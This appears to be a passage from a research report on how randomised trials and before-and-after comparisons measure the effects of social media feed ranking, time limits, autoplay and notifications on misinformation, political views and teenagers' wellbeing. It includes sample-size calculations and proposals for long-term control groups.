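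In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) question whether the ordinary feed was typical during the trial, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, some to limit the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The original study reported that the ordinary feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the time-ordered one, but did not mention these changes. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% while the emergency changes may have been in force.

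For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the time-ordered feed, the ordinary feed had about 59. Without a 24% reduction, the ordinary feed would have had about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), which is 22% fewer than the time-ordered feed rather than 41%. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently and covered slightly different periods.

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that the algorithm still influenced the time-ordered feed, because it included posts that other people had found through their ordinary feeds and then shared.

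A trial on X suggests that switching off an algorithm may also seem to do nothing because its earlier effects persist. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked or time-ordered feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Users who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations, but those who switched the other way did not become less conservative.

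The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking was removed. A company that tests a ranked feed only by removing it could therefore wrongly conclude that the feed had never affected anyone. The trial found no significant effect on well-being in either direction.

The closest evidence on short videos comes from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In the 2022 study *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, researchers paid some users to switch off personalisation for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Those who switched off personalisation used Douyin less afterwards and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who stopped using the app reported worse mental health, which the researchers had not expected.

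### Autoplay, time limits and pauses

Changes to an app's controls are easier to compare than changes to its ranking, because most trials measure time spent. TikTok tested a prompt that appears after teenagers have used the app for 60 minutes in a day. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) takes the result from a lawsuit by Kentucky. *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, 2025) describes a trial that gave teenagers short pauses, such as a six-second wait before an app opened. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), half of a group of American adults turned autoplay off.

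| Change | Participants | Length | Effect on daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt | Teenagers on TikTok | Not public | Fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107 |
| Pauses in every session | 269 Danes aged 13 to 17 | Six weeks | Activity fell by 31–36%, from an average of 3 hours 19 minutes |
| No autoplay on Netflix | 76 adults | 10–17 days | Fell by 21 minutes |

TikTok's time-limit prompt cut use by only about 1.4%, and the teenagers still spent well over an hour a day on the app. According to the lawsuit, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", though TikTok says the lawsuit took such documents out of context. Fortune (2023) reported that teenagers could opt out of the limit when it launched. The European Commission considers tools like this too easy to dismiss.

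The Danish pauses may have worked better because they came in every session, often before the teenager had become absorbed. When a pause appeared, participants gave up on opening the app 13 to 28% of the time. Use in school hours fell by 40%, and evening use fell by up to 16 minutes, which they could have spent asleep. Their satisfaction with social media did not change. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, an academic paper on the trial, confirms that it was randomised. But these teenagers had agreed to take part in an experiment about their habits, so the effect on a typical teenager would probably be smaller. Six weeks may also have been too short to learn whether people start to ignore the pauses.

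Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, had 104 people install an app that interrupted them after 15 minutes of continuous scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube Shorts. The app showed a pop-up, gradually made the screen harder to see, or made the phone vibrate more and more. The pop-up was the best at getting people to stop, particularly impulsive people, but those who did not stop at once soon rated it poorly. The app always used one of the three, chosen at random, so the study can't show how much longer people would have scrolled without an interruption.

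People also respond well to limits they choose for themselves. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, describes an experiment in which participants who set their own limits in an app used social media substantially less and were willing to pay to keep the app. Others were paid to cut back and continued to use social media less after the payments stopped. The researchers estimate that poor self-control, made worse by habit, accounts for about a third of social media use. Brookings also reports that participants lost less sleep to their phones and felt modestly better overall. However, these results come from people who wanted help, and many teenagers would never set a limit.

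The Netflix result supports the European and Californian plans to turn autoplay off for children, but it comes from adults who were mostly watching television series. On TikTok, a user usually swipes to get the next video, so the endless supply of videos may matter more than autoplay. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer, 2024) replaced endless scrolling with a feed that required people to react to each post before seeing the next. The 30 participants remembered the posts better, but most found the design frustrating. A company would probably need something gentler, such as a feed that stops after 20 videos until the user chooses to continue.

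Notifications are another promising target. In Meta's analysis, a third of teenagers' Instagram sessions between midnight and 4 a.m. began with one. Turning notifications off at night could prevent at most about a third of those sessions, and probably fewer, because some teenagers would have opened the app anyway. To measure the effect, Meta could silence night-time notifications for half of a random sample of teenagers and compare how often the two halves were scrolling at 2 a.m. It should also count time on other apps as far as it can, since a teenager who leaves Instagram may open TikTok.

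### Changes made for everyone at once

Platforms often change a feed for all users without keeping a control group, so researchers have to compare the periods before and after the change. The 24% fall in misinformation that Bagchi and colleagues found on Facebook comes from such a comparison. It suggests that a platform can reduce misinformation quickly when it wants to, but news changes a lot around an election, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Some Facebook employees have said that the company later dropped the emergency measures because it wanted to grow.

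YouTube made a similar change in 2019 by recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. At the end of that year, it said the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by an average of 70%. But YouTube chose both the definition of "borderline" and the measure, and the figure does not show whether anyone was better off. Viewers could also have found the same videos by searching or on another site.

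### Why rare, severe harm is hard to test

The worst harms, such as suicide attempts, are rare enough that a trial needs a huge number of people to detect a change. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 users of an ordinary feed suffer a certain severe harm in a year, and a safer feed would reduce that to 8. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. They can work out how many users they need with a standard formula:

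*users in each group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, 0.0010 and 0.0008. The test would need about 350,000 people in each group.

Groups of that size would have about 350 cases on the ordinary feed and 280 on the safer one. Chance typically shifts the gap between the groups by about 25 cases, so a difference of 70 would usually be detectable. With 5,000 people in each group, which is a large trial by academic standards, the expected numbers are 5 and 4, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In practice, only a platform can recruit the 700,000 people needed for the larger trial.

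A trial can be smaller if it includes only people at high risk. If the harm affected 1% of them and the safer feed cut that to 0.8%, 35,000 people in each group would be enough. But the company would have to work out which teenagers were vulnerable, which raises the same privacy problems as any system that infers who is depressed. It would also have to find out who had come to harm. The company does not know which users have been in hospital, so it would need their consent to check medical records or have to rely on surveys that the most unwell people might not answer.

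Researchers can avoid some of this by measuring a more common outcome. About 1,600 people in each group are enough to detect an average change of 0.1 standard deviations in depression scores, but an average can hide severe harm to a few people. Counting the harmful videos in a feed is easier still, but the trial of the toxicity filter shows why a lower count doesn't prove that users' health has improved.

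### What short trials on individuals miss

In most trials, researchers change individual participants' feeds for a few weeks while everyone else's stay the same. Felton (2026) argues in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that such trials are a poor test of whether social media has harmed a generation of teenagers. Felton's argument is about giving up social media altogether, but most of it also applies to changing a feed.

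A trial may miss harm that continues after its cause is removed. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may go on doing so after three weeks without them, so the trial would find little benefit even if social media had started the habit. The trial on X found a similar problem with political effects. Felton also allows that a trial could overstate the benefit, if people feel better at first because the change is new and then return to normal.

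Friends' influence on each other also makes trials harder to interpret. Suppose a trial caps dieting videos for one girl but not for her classmates. They may still send her the videos and talk about diets at lunch, in which case the trial would underestimate what the cap could do if everyone had it. A girl who leaves an app that all her friends still use may also feel left out, which wouldn't happen if they all left together.

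Small trials also leave out creators' reactions. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce hostility more if a whole platform adopted them, because creators would then post more constructive material. That is plausible, but Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score pushed creators toward less constructive material.

The result of a trial may also depend on when it is run. In a computer simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a time-ordered feed raised engagement in about a third of the months and lowered it in the rest. An experiment run in a single month could therefore misrepresent the effect over the whole year.

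To capture the effects of friends, Felton recommends trials that assign whole groups, such as schools, instead of individuals. These need more people because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. The increase is:

*1 + (group size − 1) × similarity within groups*

Similarity runs from 0, where classmates are no more alike than strangers, to 1, where they are identical. In schools of 1,000 pupils, a similarity of just 0.001 would double the number of pupils needed in each group from 350,000 to 700,000, or 700 schools. Comparing schools would still not capture the effect on creators, who post for a whole country or more. To measure that effect, a platform would have to release the change in some countries before others.

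### Control groups that last

Platforms already have the users and software for much better trials. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021) proposed that governments ask companies to add measures of harm to the A/B tests they already run. The first tests, in New Zealand, would examine whether recommendations draw people towards violent extremist content. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to go further and withhold feed changes from some users for much longer, so that slow effects have time to appear.

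| Proposal | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm measures in ordinary A/B tests | Quick effects of a particular change | Slow effects, and effects on friends and creators |
| A control group that lasts a year or more | Slow effects, and the combined effect of many small changes | Effects on friends and creators |
| Releasing a change in some regions first | Effects on friends and, in large regions, on creators | Small effects, because there are few regions to compare |
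| Published figures on harm among all users | Whether harm is rising or falling | The cause |

A long-term control group seems the most useful addition, because companies release so many small changes that testing each for two weeks could miss a gradual decline. Published figures would help outsiders hold a company to its commitments, especially if every platform had to calculate them the same way. Bagchi and colleagues also want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms. Otherwise, a company could improve its feed during a study without the researchers knowing.

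Companies can reasonably object that their ranking systems are trade secrets and that detailed results could help creators get round a safeguard. Knott and colleagues answer the trade-secret objection by asking only for an algorithm's effects, not its design or the personal data it uses. Companies may also reasonably worry that a bad result will be used in a lawsuit, as TikTok's and Meta's internal research has been. That risk discourages them from doing the research at all, so the law would probably have to require the tests instead of relying on volunteers.

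The hardest objection is that a control group may come to harm, as critics of TikTok's experiment on repetitive videos say happened. A company could avoid much of that danger by withholding the year's new features for raising watch time from a small group of teenagers, while giving them every new safeguard as soon as it was ready. The comparison would show whether those features had made other teenagers sleep less or become more depressed. To test the safeguards, the company would still need to withhold them from some users, but it could do so briefly and with the precautions that medical researchers take.
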